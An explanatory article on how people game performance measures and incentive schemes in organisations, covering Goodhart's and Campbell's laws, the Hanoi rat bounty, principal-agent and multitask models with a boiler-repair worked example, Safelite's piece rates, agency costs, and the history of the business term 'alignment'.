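# How incentive schemes and performance indices are gamed in organisations

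## What it means to game a measure

Gaming a measure means raising a number through actions that do not serve the goal the number stands for, whether or not those actions break a rule. This can happen when an organisation cannot directly observe what it wants, uses a number it can observe instead, and attaches pay, rank, funding or punishment to it. Many people know the problem through Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

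Suppose a landlord employs technicians to keep the boilers in its flats working. Its goal is warm homes. The landlord cannot watch every technician, so it counts completed repairs and pays a £100 bonus to anyone who completes 20 in a week. The count is the measure, a number that stands for something harder to observe. Twenty repairs is the target, and it is also a threshold because the bonus jumps from nothing to £100 at that point. The rule that ties the bonus to the count is an incentive scheme. Economists call the landlord the principal, who delegates the work, and the technician the agent, who does the work and knows more about how it went. If the landlord combined the count with tenants' ratings and punctuality into one score, it would have an index.

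A technician who plans a better route raises the visit count by reaching more flats and warming more homes, which is not gaming. A technician who tightens a leaking valve that needs replacing, then returns a fortnight later to tighten it again, is gaming the count, though this may break no rule. The count rises by two, but the tenant still has a faulty boiler.

### Where the idea came from

Doubts about performance measures are older than the laws that now carry people's names. In 1938 Clarence Ridley, director of the American city managers' association, and his assistant Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, reviewed ways of evaluating police, fire, library and other city services. According to *Holding accountability to account*, they concluded that numerical measures mostly did not suit such work. Most services had several purposes, which were hard to define and harder to weigh against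 one another. It was also impossible to tell whether one city outperformed another because its staff worked better or because its conditions were easier.

The sociologist Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) describes how production statistics affected staff in a public employment office. When managers rated interviewers by the number of cases they handled, the interviewers hurried through interviews and made poor placements. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place, at the expense of those who most needed the service. Counting placements was closer to the office's goal than counting cases, but staff still found a way to raise the count that did little for that goal.

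V. F. Ridgway discussed such cases in a 1956 article on the "dysfunctional consequences" of performance measurement. According to Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, Ridgway called measures useful tools but warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease". Ridgway found harm from single measures, several measures used together and composite scores, according to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, so adding more measures would not necessarily solve the problem. Ridgway's most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that employees tend to read even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job, which means a measure can change behaviour even when no bonus depends on it.

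Goodhart's law came from central banking and at first had little to do with cheating. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to show that the public's demand for money had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. If that relation held, the Bank could control the stock of money through interest rates alone, and in 1971 the authorities gave up direct ceilings on bank lending. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, included interest-bearing deposits and grew far faster than the relation predicted. Within a couple of years the estimated relation for broad money had broken down, though the one for a narrower measure held up.

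Other countries had similar trouble. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened such relations anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for whichever total a central bank had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year, he remarked that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control. The paper was reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. He has since described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. It overlaps with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under an old policy mislead under a new one.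 The usual telling leaves out Goodhart's further point that the principal can also have a stake in the gaming, because authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it and may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr blamed the people who design rewards. The updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the observation that people and animals find out what brings a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often to the near exclusion of everything else. A landlord who pays for repairs while hoping for warm homes commits Kerr's folly. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent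 may be a sensible way to do so. For instance, the landlord may need both speed and thoroughness, and pay for speed because technicians already care about thoroughness. Their objection means that a gap between reward and goal does not by itself prove that the designer made a mistake.

In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, set out what became known as Campbell's law. It holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In Chicago, voting returns had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until shortly before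 he wrote. He took his examples seriously but called the evidence predominantly anecdotal.

alexwlchan's *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* distinguishes the two laws, which are easy to confuse. Goodhart's law concerns the value of the measure, while Campbell's concerns the social pressure and corruption that the measure causes. In the boiler firm, Goodhart's law covers the landlord, who can no longer learn much from the count, and Campbell's also covers the tenant, whose valve still leaks.

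The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) was the upper second-class degree, from which employers and tutors learn less about a student the more everyone expects to get one. She took the idea, and its attribution to Goodhart, from Keith Hoskin, who had written in a 1996 chapter on accountability that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart described only a tendency. Strathern's and Hoskin's sentences are more absolute, although a measure can lose some of its value under pressure and still be worth having.

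### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure can diverge from its goal without anyone gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause a measure and its goal to diverge, and addresses public policy and machine learning as well as organisations.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Suppose that M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure. Anyone who selects for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. For example, suppose skill accounts for half of the variation in technicians' weekly repair counts, and luck, such as light traffic or simple faults, accounts for the other half. If both follow a normal distribution, a technician who finishes ten more repairs than average owes, on average, five of them to skill. A landlord who promotes the technicians at the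 top of one week's list will find many of them less impressive later. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, even when nobody games it.

In the extremal case, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Among technicians who do between 12 and 20 repairs a week, those who do more may well leave more homes warm. At 35 a week, technicians have no time to test a boiler before leaving, so extra repairs lead to extra return visits. The landlord may have extrapolated a straight line from data that covered only ordinary weeks, or the work itself may change at that speed. A technician who skips the test on purpose to reach the bonus is gaming the measure, but one who is honestly trying to keep up with the landlord's demands is not.

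Causal failure comes from the principal's own intervention. Suppose technicians who file their reports promptly also do the best repairs, because conscientious people do both. The landlord then installs software that files every report immediately. Promptness rises to 100 per cent, but repairs do not improve, and promptness no longer indicates which technicians are good. If the landlord expected better repairs, he or she made a mistake about cause and effect. If a manager bought the software to impress the board, the manager is now the agent, and the purchase is gaming.

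The adversarial mechanism requires an agent whose goals differ from the principal's. Sometimes the agent knows which number the principal will look at and acts accordingly. In other cases the principal creates the motive by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant express the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the principal's measure. The technician still wants a short day but now also wants a high repair count, and so looks for a way to raise it that the landlord never considered, such as entering one visit as two repairs.

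Only the adversarial mechanism always involves gaming, although an agent can game a measure by exploiting any of the others. Whether gaming has occurred affects what a principal should do next. If a landlord's best technicians in January look ordinary in February, the landlord should first suspect luck. In that case the remedy is a longer run of figures, since an investigation would find nobody to blame.

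### Five ways to game

When agents do game a measure, their methods fall roughly into five groups.

- Shifting effort. Technicians drop the safety check, which nobody counts, to fit in another repair. Economists call this effort substitution and have built a formal model of it. Blau's hurried interviewers did much the same. The historian Jerry Z. Muller, author of *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), gives "teaching to the test" in American schools as the best-known example.
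- Choosing easy cases. Technicians take the flats with simple faults and leave the old boilers to colleagues. Employment services call the practice creaming. Muller describes surgeons who protect their published success rates by refusing patients with complex problems.
- Moving results in time. A technician who already has 20 repairs this week holds Friday's last job over to Monday. Campbell, drawing on Jerome Skolnick's research of 1966, reported a police version. Some American departments answered to their superiors for the share of crimes they solved, and officers could put off recording a complaint until they had solved it.
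- Redefining what is counted. One visit becomes two repairs. Where promotion depends on the rate of major crime, Muller notes, some police officers record serious offences as minor ones.
- Falsifying. A technician enters a visit that never took place. Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the police figures, and believed that many of these confessions were false.

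Muller presents his examples as general patterns, without figures, so they show how people can game a measure but not how often they do.

The methods differ in how accurate the number remains. Technicians who shift effort or pick easy flats still carry out every repair they list, but if they falsify the list, an auditor with access to the flats could prove it wrong. Agents who use the milder methods may not see themselves as gaming. Some come to treat the count as the goal itself, a confusion researchers call surrogation.

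People also disagree about where gaming begins. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each child's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and argued that they had delivered the agreed goal of a higher score on that test. Campbell reported that most observers thought this scandalous, but tutoring children on similar questions from other tests remained a matter of debate. Whether an action counts as gaming depends on the goal, which the people who set up the scheme may never have written down.

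### Cobras and rats

Discussions of perverse incentives often open with a doubtful story about colonial Delhi. In the story, British officials worried about cobras offer a bounty for each dead snake, and people start breeding cobras for the money. When the officials find out and cancel the bounty, the breeders release their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. Manheim and Garrabrant, who use the name for one of their categories, call the events "supposed". Friends of Snakes, an Indian snake society that looked into the history, concluded that the episode "almost certainly never happened". The story can still illustrate an argument about incentives, but it should not be used as evidence.

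A similar story from Hanoi has much better support. The historian Michael Vann found it in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, in a dossier on the "destruction of animals in the city". According to Gilbert (2018), *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, the dossier held more than a hundred sheets recording daily rat kills in the spring and early summer of 1902. The totals rose from about 500 a day to more than 20,000. The French feared that plague would arrive from China, and rats had bred freely in the city's new sewers. The dossier contained little about the policy behind the figures, so Vann spent about six years piecing the rest together from other archives in France and Vietnam, memoirs and medical records.

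The authorities in Hanoi offered a bounty of about a cent for each dead rat. They asked for only the tails, to keep thousands of carcasses away from city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the outskirts of the city. A catcher could cut off a rat's tail, collect the cent, and release the rat to breed. Inspectors then found farms in suburban villages where people raised rats for their tails, and later a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

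With each of these tricks, a tail no longer meant one rat fewer in Hanoi. The farms fit Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra effect especially well, because before the bounty nobody had reason to breed rats, so officials had no reason to allow for it when they chose what to count. It is harder to say how much of the total came from such schemes. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives a figure of 20,112 rats for 21 June 1902, but notes that the records are disorganised and incomplete. Catchers also killed a great many sewer rats, and the daily totals do not distinguish these from farmed ones.

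## Why rewarding a measure can weaken its link to the goal

If the officials in Hanoi had doubled the rat bounty, both hunting rats in the sewers and farming rats would have paid better. The officials would have received more tails without knowing how many more sewer rats had died. Economists use simple models of this problem to work out how strong a reward should be and when the principal is better off offering none.

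### The principal-agent problem

A principal usually sees some result of the agent's work but not the effort behind it. This is true of shareholders and managers, whose conflict Jensen and Meckling analysed in 1976, and of a landlord and a boiler technician. On a flat wage, the technician gains nothing by working harder. If pay depends on results, it also depends partly on luck, and the technician loses money in a week of heavy traffic. People who dislike risk want extra pay for accepting it, so strong incentives are expensive.

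In the standard model, the agent has one task and puts effort t into it. The principal sees only x = t + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The wage is αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus per unit of the measure. Effort brings the principal a benefit B(t) and costs the agent C(t). An agent with risk aversion r values the uncertain wage at its average less ½rα²σ². The best bonus is then

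α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)

where B′ is the benefit of a little more effort and C″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. Without noise, α equals B′, so the agent receives the full value of any extra work. The noisier the measure, the weaker the bonus should be.

This theory fits the facts poorly. Many employers pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees. These studies did not support the prediction that incentives are weaker where conditions are more uncertain, and some found the opposite.

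### Effort substitution

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, looked for the explanation in the agent's other tasks. In their model, t lists the agent's effort on each task, x lists the measures and α lists the bonuses. The principal and agent together gain B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the noise and αᵀΣα is the variance of the agent's pay. The salary β drops out because it only moves money between them. The agent chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus the cost of effort, so a bonus affects which work the agent does as well as how much.

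Suppose a technician is willing to work eight hours a day and does not mind how the time is divided between repairing boilers and checking them for gas leaks. On a flat wage, the technician splits the day evenly, as the landlord asks. The landlord then starts paying a bonus for each repair but not for checks, because nobody can tell a careful check from a glance. Each hour of checking now means losing an hour's bonus, so the technician spends all eight hours on repairs. If the value of a day is the hours of repair multiplied by the hours of checking, it falls from 4 × 4 = 16 to 8 × 0 = 0. Even a penny bonus would have this effect, since the technician has no other reason to prefer either task.

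Holmstrom and Milgrom model a home renovation in which the homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best of the contracts they consider pays a fixed sum and no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They suggest that this is why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

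The tasks need not compete so completely. If the principal can measure only task 1, the best bonus for it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure of task 1. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. If there is no noise and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the best bonus is 1 − C₁₂. It falls from 1 when the tasks do not compete to nearly zero when C₁₂ is close to 1. The formula assumes that the agent does some of the unmeasured task without a bonus for it.

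### When the bonus also pays for gaming

In George Baker's 1992 model, an agent learns something about each case before deciding how hard to work on it. Suppose a technician's pay depends on a count. An hour in an old flat is worth 1.5 to the landlord but adds 0.5 to the count, while an hour in a new flat is worth 0.5 and adds 1.5. If the two kinds of flat are equally common, an hour's work adds as much to the count as it is worth, on average across the flats. But if the burden of work in each flat rises with the square of the effort, the technician puts three times as much effort into the new flats, where it is worth a third as much.

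Outright gaming makes the mismatch worse. Divide the technician's effort into three kinds:

- a is useful work that the landlord measures, such as proper repairs
- u is useful work that the landlord does not measure, such as safety checks
- g is gaming, such as the paperwork that turns one visit into two

The goal is worth a + u and the measure equals a + g, so effort a raises both, u raises only the goal, and g raises only the measure. Effort costs the technician ½(a² + u² + g²), and the landlord pays a salary plus a bonus of b per unit of the measure. Raising a slightly earns the technician b per unit and costs a per unit, so the technician stops at a = b. Likewise, g = b. Unmeasured work earns nothing, so u = 0.

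The net value of the arrangement is the value of the goal minus the cost of all the effort, or b − ½(b² + b²) = b − b².

| Bonus b | Measure a + g | Goal a + u | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

A landlord who looked only at the measure would choose the largest bonus in the table, which is the worst of them. The landlord also pays for the effort spent on gaming, because nobody takes the job unless total pay covers all the effort it involves.

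If the technician chose effort for the sake of the goal, a and u would both be 1, g would be 0, and the net value would be 1. If gaming were impossible but checks still went unmeasured, the net value would be b − ½b², which peaks at 1/2 when b = 1. The missing checks therefore lower the net value by 1/2, and gaming lowers it by another 1/4 even when the landlord sets the best possible bonus. There is no effort substitution here, because the technician does no checks whatever the bonus.

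*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is the mismatch between the effort that raises the measure and the effort that serves the goal, and it can be shown as an angle between two vectors. In the example, one unit of a, u or g changes the goal by 1, 1 or 0 respectively, and the measure by 1, 0 or 1. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are 60 degrees apart. With costs of this form and no risk, the best bonus secures a share of the attainable value equal to the squared cosine of the angle, which is 1/4 here, as in the table. Noise lowers the best bonus further, from 1/2 to 1/(2 + rσ²). Averaging over more weeks reduces the noise but does not change the angle.

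### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is a weaker reward. In the example, the landlord should pay half the bonus that would be right if gaming were impossible. In the eight-hour case, the landlord should pay no bonus, but only because the technician willingly works a full day without one. If the technician would do no work without a bonus, a flawed one may be better than none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave this way. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also had a reason to protect the restaurant's future value because they owned it, whereas a manager on a strong sales bonus might not. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring one person's sales was the best predictor that a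 firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows that effort substitution is the cause.

A principal can also regroup tasks into different jobs. The landlord could have one technician do repairs for a strong bonus and another do safety checks on a salary, so neither could neglect one task for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, even with two identical agents, it can be best to give one all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the rest. They assume that there are many small tasks, that the principal can separate them freely, and that the errors in measuring them are unrelated. Many jobs cannot be divided this way. For example, the technician who repairs a boiler controls both how quickly and how carefully the work is done. Corts (2007) describes the same problem for a salesperson who both sells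 and looks after customers. If sales are the only measure, the firm cannot shift effort from one to the other.

Where bonuses work badly, rules can replace them. Banning side jobs during working hours gives the technician fewer other uses for that time, which makes work for the landlord relatively more attractive. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such bans should be strictest for staff whose output is hard to measure, while people on high commission can have more freedom. They see much bureaucratic rigidity as a sensible response to poor measurement. Their argument depends on employers being able to forbid an activity more easily than they can monitor how much of it happens.

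A better measure reduces the distortion itself. If audits double the cost of gaming in the worked example, the best bonus rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the net value from 1/4 to 1/3. If the landlord instead counts safety checks, so that the measure becomes a + u + g, the best bonus is again 2/3 but the net value is 2/3. Counting the neglected work adds five times as much value here as the audits do (5/12 against 1/12). These figures exclude the cost of the audits and of the new count, and hold only if technicians cannot fake the checks.

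The landlord could instead rely on the judgement of an experienced supervisor, who may be able to see a + u even though nobody could prove it in court. If the landlord promises a bonus of 1 for each unit of value that the supervisor sees, the technician chooses a = u = 1 and does no gaming, which yields the full value of 1. However, the landlord then owes a bonus of 2 that no court will enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy modelled such promises in 1994. Suppose the landlord keeps all the net value, and a broken promise means a permanent return to the old bonus on the count. Breaking the promise saves the landlord 2 once but loses 0.75 in every later period. At an interest rate of i per period, those losses are worth 0.75/i today, so the landlord has reason to keep the promise only if i is below 37.5 per cent. A technician who expects to leave soon has less reason to believe the promise. The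 supervisor must also be fair and hard to fool, or the technician will put effort into impressing the supervisor instead.

The principal can also choose agents for what they care about. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and lower emissions, so the board cannot give each aim to a different person. The board can measure profit well and emissions badly, so it ties pay mostly to profit. This tilts the manager's decisions too far towards profit, but a larger bonus for cutting emissions would encourage gaming. In the model, the board does best by hiring someone who cares more about emissions than it does, then making the profit bonus even stronger and the emissions bonus even weaker. The advantage disappears if the measures are perfect or useless, or if the manager knows nothing that the board does not.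 The board must also be able to tell what candidates care about. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) makes a similar case for chief executives who put social aims or technological ambition ahead of shareholder value.

### Piece rates at Safelite

Strong rewards for a simple count can work well. The best-known evidence is Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), a study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum close to their old pay. It introduced the scheme in stages, and Lazear had monthly records for about 3,000 workers over 19 months, so he could compare the same people under both systems.

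Output per worker rose by about 44 per cent after Safelite switched to piece rates. Roughly half of that came from existing workers, whose output rose by about 22 per cent. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, since piece rates attract and keep fast installers. Pay per worker rose by only about 10 per cent, and profits increased. Safelite did not assign the scheme at random, but it introduced it at staggered dates, which makes it less likely that a general rise in demand explains the result.

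Installers could have rushed their work, and the models help explain why this did not spoil the scheme. A badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or cracks, the customer complains, and the company can look up who fitted it. That installer then had to fix it without pay. In the worked example, if a gamed unit earns the technician b but later costs them an expected q, the amount of gaming is g = b − q, and zero once q is at least b. Without gaming, a bonus of 1 yields 1/2 instead of nothing. Installers could hardly invent jobs either, since each job began with a customer's damaged car. Safelite's results are therefore a poor guide to work whose faults take years to appear or are hard to trace to one person.

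### When pushing a measure harder does harm

The models so far concern how an agent responds to a reward. A principal can also use a measure to select agents, for example by promoting only the technicians with the highest counts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens as the selection cut-off keeps rising. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and distinguish four outcomes.

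| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the cut-off rises | A case where this occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Its average rises towards its maximum, and the measure still helps to rank those selected | The goal has a heavy tail, the gap has a light one, and they are independent |
| Benign | Its average rises towards its maximum, but its correlation with the measure fades to zero | Both follow a normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the gap |
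| Weak | Its average stays below some ceiling | The goal has a light tail, the gap has a heavy one, and they are independent |
| Strong | Its average falls towards its minimum | The gap has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest |

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. This matters because a very high M requires an extreme value in at least one of its parts, usually the part that produces extremes more often.

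In the benign case, suppose the goal has a variance of 3 and the gap an independent variance of 1. Raising the cut-off by one point then raises the average G of the technicians selected by about three quarters of a point, so a stricter cut-off still selects better technicians. The correlation between M and G is 0.87 among all technicians, but only about 0.3 among those whose M is more than five standard deviations above average. The landlord should still prefer this group to the rest, but should give little weight to the ranking within it.

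Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong outcome in which low values of the goal make very large gaps likely, as might happen if the least skilled technicians inflated their counts the most. In one version, each doubling of a high cut-off reduces the average value of the goal to about a quarter of what it was, so the landlord would do better to choose at random. A heavier tail in the gap makes matters worse when goal and gap are independent, but in this constructed case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A principal therefore needs to know how errors relate to the goal as well as how large they can get.

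These results describe selection from a fixed population in which nobody tries to raise their own score. They also leave out the cost of producing a high score. In the worked example above, the goal rises in step with the measure up to b = 2, which looks harmless by this classification, but the effort costs twice what the goal is worth.

### Why better weights may not be enough

A landlord worried about neglected tasks might combine speed, safety and tenants' ratings into an index, weighting each by its importance. This can draw attention to overlooked work. But the weights reflect how much the landlord values each result, and changing them does not change how a given bonus affects speed or safety.

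In *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings*, van de Poll (2026) argues that even a carefully designed incentive scheme can help one objective while harming another, and that a combined score hides the harm. Suppose that, after weighting, a bonus for fast repairs adds 3 through speed and takes away 2 through safety. Its net effect is 1 and the total size of its effects is 5, so van de Poll's index of conflict is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The combined score shows only the gain of 1. Van de Poll also claims that such conflict usually harms mature organisations more than badly allocated effort does, but the percentages behind this claim are assumed rather than measured.

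A later paper, *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (van de Poll, 2026), makes a narrower claim. A scheme with opposing effects is inefficient only if the organisation has a better design available, after counting the cost of the change. Slower service may be justified if it improves safety. In one constructed example, a firm spends eight units of effort on a mechanism with the effects just described and two on another that yields 2.5 per unit, for a total of 13. Moving all ten units to the other mechanism yields 25. Redesigning the first so that its harm shrinks from 2 to 0.2 yields 26 after costs, only 1 more. If the other mechanism yields just 0.5 per unit, the firm starts at 9 and can reach at most 10 by moving effort, so the redesign, which still yields 26, is worth far more.

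## How business came to speak of alignment

In business, alignment means either matching an agent's interests to a principal's or matching the parts of an organisation to its strategy. Managers and economists worked on both problems well before they commonly used the word. AI researchers began using it in 2014 for the problem of giving machines the goals people want them to have, and some have since drawn on the economics of contracts and delegation.

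### Objectives in place of supervision

Peter Drucker described the idea of alignment in other words in *Management by Objectives and Self-Control*, a chapter of his 1954 book *The Practice of Management*. Everyone's efforts in a business, he wrote, "must all pull in the same direction", without gaps, friction or duplicated work. He did not think this happened by itself. Every manager, from the head of the company to the production foreman, needed clear objectives for what their unit should contribute. Managers would draft these objectives themselves, subject to their superiors' approval, and could then check their own results and correct their own mistakes. Drucker meant this system to steer people without outside supervision, and he hoped that self-control would replace "management by domination".

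Drucker did not claim to have invented the practice. DuPont first used it after the First World War, as Drucker recounted in *What Results Should You Expect*, and Alfred Sloan was using it at General Motors by the mid-1920s.

One of Drucker's examples was General Electric, whose travelling auditors examined each unit at least once a year but gave their report to the unit's own manager instead of to head office. Drucker thought this explained much of managers' trust in the company. A manager gains little by inflating a figure that nobody else will use. But General Electric also wanted objective measurements to replace personal supervision and subjective appraisals. Once head office appraises managers by their figures, the managers have a reason to game them. If a bonus depends on reaching an agreed objective, they also have a reason to propose an easy one.

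Accountants had a different term for the problem. Robert Anthony, a Harvard professor who helped to establish management control as a subject in the 1960s, wrote about "goal congruence". A control system has it when what people do in their own interest also serves the organisation. Anthony judged a measure or reward by asking what it leads people to do in their own interest, and whether that is good for the organisation. A £100 bonus for 20 repairs fails on the second question if technicians respond by recording one visit as two. Drucker wanted managers to adopt the company's objectives as their own, while Anthony took self-interest as given and tried to direct it.

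### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, put the conflict between owners and managers in terms of costs. They began with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, cannot be expected to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of three things:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent. They include the cost of budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspections.
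- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, such as an independent audit of the accounts.
- The residual loss is what the principal still loses, after monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for the principal.

Suppose a founder owns all of a boiler-repair company, which is worth £1 million if run purely for profit. The founder could take three luxuries at the company's expense. A sports car would cost the company £100,000 and be worth £60,000 to the founder. Buying overpriced parts from a cousin would cost £40,000 and be worth £25,000 in family goodwill. Long lunches would cost £20,000 in lost work and be worth £15,000. As sole owner, the founder bears the full cost of each luxury and refuses them all. After selling half the company, the founder would bear only half of each cost, or £50,000, £20,000 and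 £10,000, and would want all three.

Investors who foresee this will pay £420,000 for half the company, not £500,000, because with all three luxuries it is worth only £840,000. The founder can get a better price by accepting some controls. Suppose audits costing £10,000 would stop the founder buying the car, and a guarantee costing £5,000 would prevent the deals with the cousin. Stopping the lunches would cost too much. The company is then worth £965,000, and the agency costs are £10,000 for monitoring, £5,000 for bonding and £20,000 of residual loss from the lunches.

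| In £ thousands | Value of company | Founder's cash from sale | Founder's remaining share | Value of luxuries to founder | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder keeps everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Founder sells half, no controls | 840 | 420 | 420 | 100 | 940 |
| Founder sells half, with controls | 965 | 482.5 | 482.5 | 15 | 980 |

The founder is £40,000 better off with the controls than without them, so has reason to volunteer for supervision. The sale still costs the founder £20,000 overall. It is worthwhile only if having the cash brings at least that much benefit, perhaps by paying for a profitable project or spreading the founder's wealth over more than one company.

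In Jensen and Meckling's general version, an owner who keeps 95 per cent of the shares weighs each dollar of company money spent on luxuries against 95 cents of personal wealth. They prove that the owner bears the whole fall in the company's value, because outsiders pay only for what they expect the company to be worth once the owner's behaviour changes. The proof assumes that investors forecast that behaviour without bias. If the investors in the example expected no luxuries and paid £500,000 for shares worth £420,000, they would lose £80,000.

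Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably the manager's weaker motive to look for profitable new ventures as his or her stake in the firm fell. This makes the problem harder than the example of luxuries suggests, because an auditor can find a sports car in the accounts but has no record of a venture that the manager never looked for.

Jensen and Meckling argued that an arrangement with agency costs is wasteful only if a feasible alternative would do better after all its own costs. They compared treating agency costs as proof of waste to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. The size of agency costs depends partly on how hard it is to devise "an index for compensating the manager" that correlates with the owner's welfare. Multitask models later showed that this correlation is not enough to make an index a good basis for pay.

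An agent whose interests match one principal's may harm another. Jensen and Meckling considered an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a company and wants to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur keeps most of the gain if a risky project succeeds, while the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Lenders who understand this will refuse the loan, charge more or restrict what the company may do. A salaried manager, by contrast, may avoid risks that shareholders would like to take, because a wage resembles a debt that the company owes. Jensen and Meckling suggested share options as one remedy, because options pay out when the company does very well.

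### The word enters agency theory and pay codes

In their article, Jensen and Meckling wrote that incentive pay could "more closely identify" the manager's interests with those of outside shareholders. A later writer would say that it aligns those interests, but the article does not appear to use the word "align".

The word "alignment" was close to its modern form by the time of Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989), a review that introduced the theory to many management scholars. The review distinguishes two problems, which TheorizeIt's *Agency theory* summarises. One arises when the principal and agent have conflicting goals and the principal cannot easily verify what the agent does, and the other when they have different attitudes to risk. According to Eisenhardt, the case for paying by results is that it can "coalign" the agent's preferences with the principal's, because the same actions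 reward both. This fails when an agent games a measure, because the agent is then rewarded for actions that do not benefit the principal.

By 2012 the phrase was standard enough for critics of agency theory to use it. In *Has Agency Theory Run its Course*, Cuevas-Rodríguez, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman (2012) discussed mechanisms for "aligning" the interests of principals and agents, but questioned whether those interests conflict as much as the theory assumes. They also reviewed complaints that the theory is too pessimistic about people and oversimplifies their attitudes to risk. If managers already care about the company, a board that assumes they do not may spend too much on controlling them.

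Regulators adopted the language of alignment for directors' pay. Under the United Kingdom's Combined Code of 1998, companies were supposed to design performance-related pay to align directors' interests with those of shareholders and give directors "keen incentives" to perform. This goes further than Jensen and Meckling's 1976 model, because they left very large companies, whose managers own little or no stock, for a later paper.

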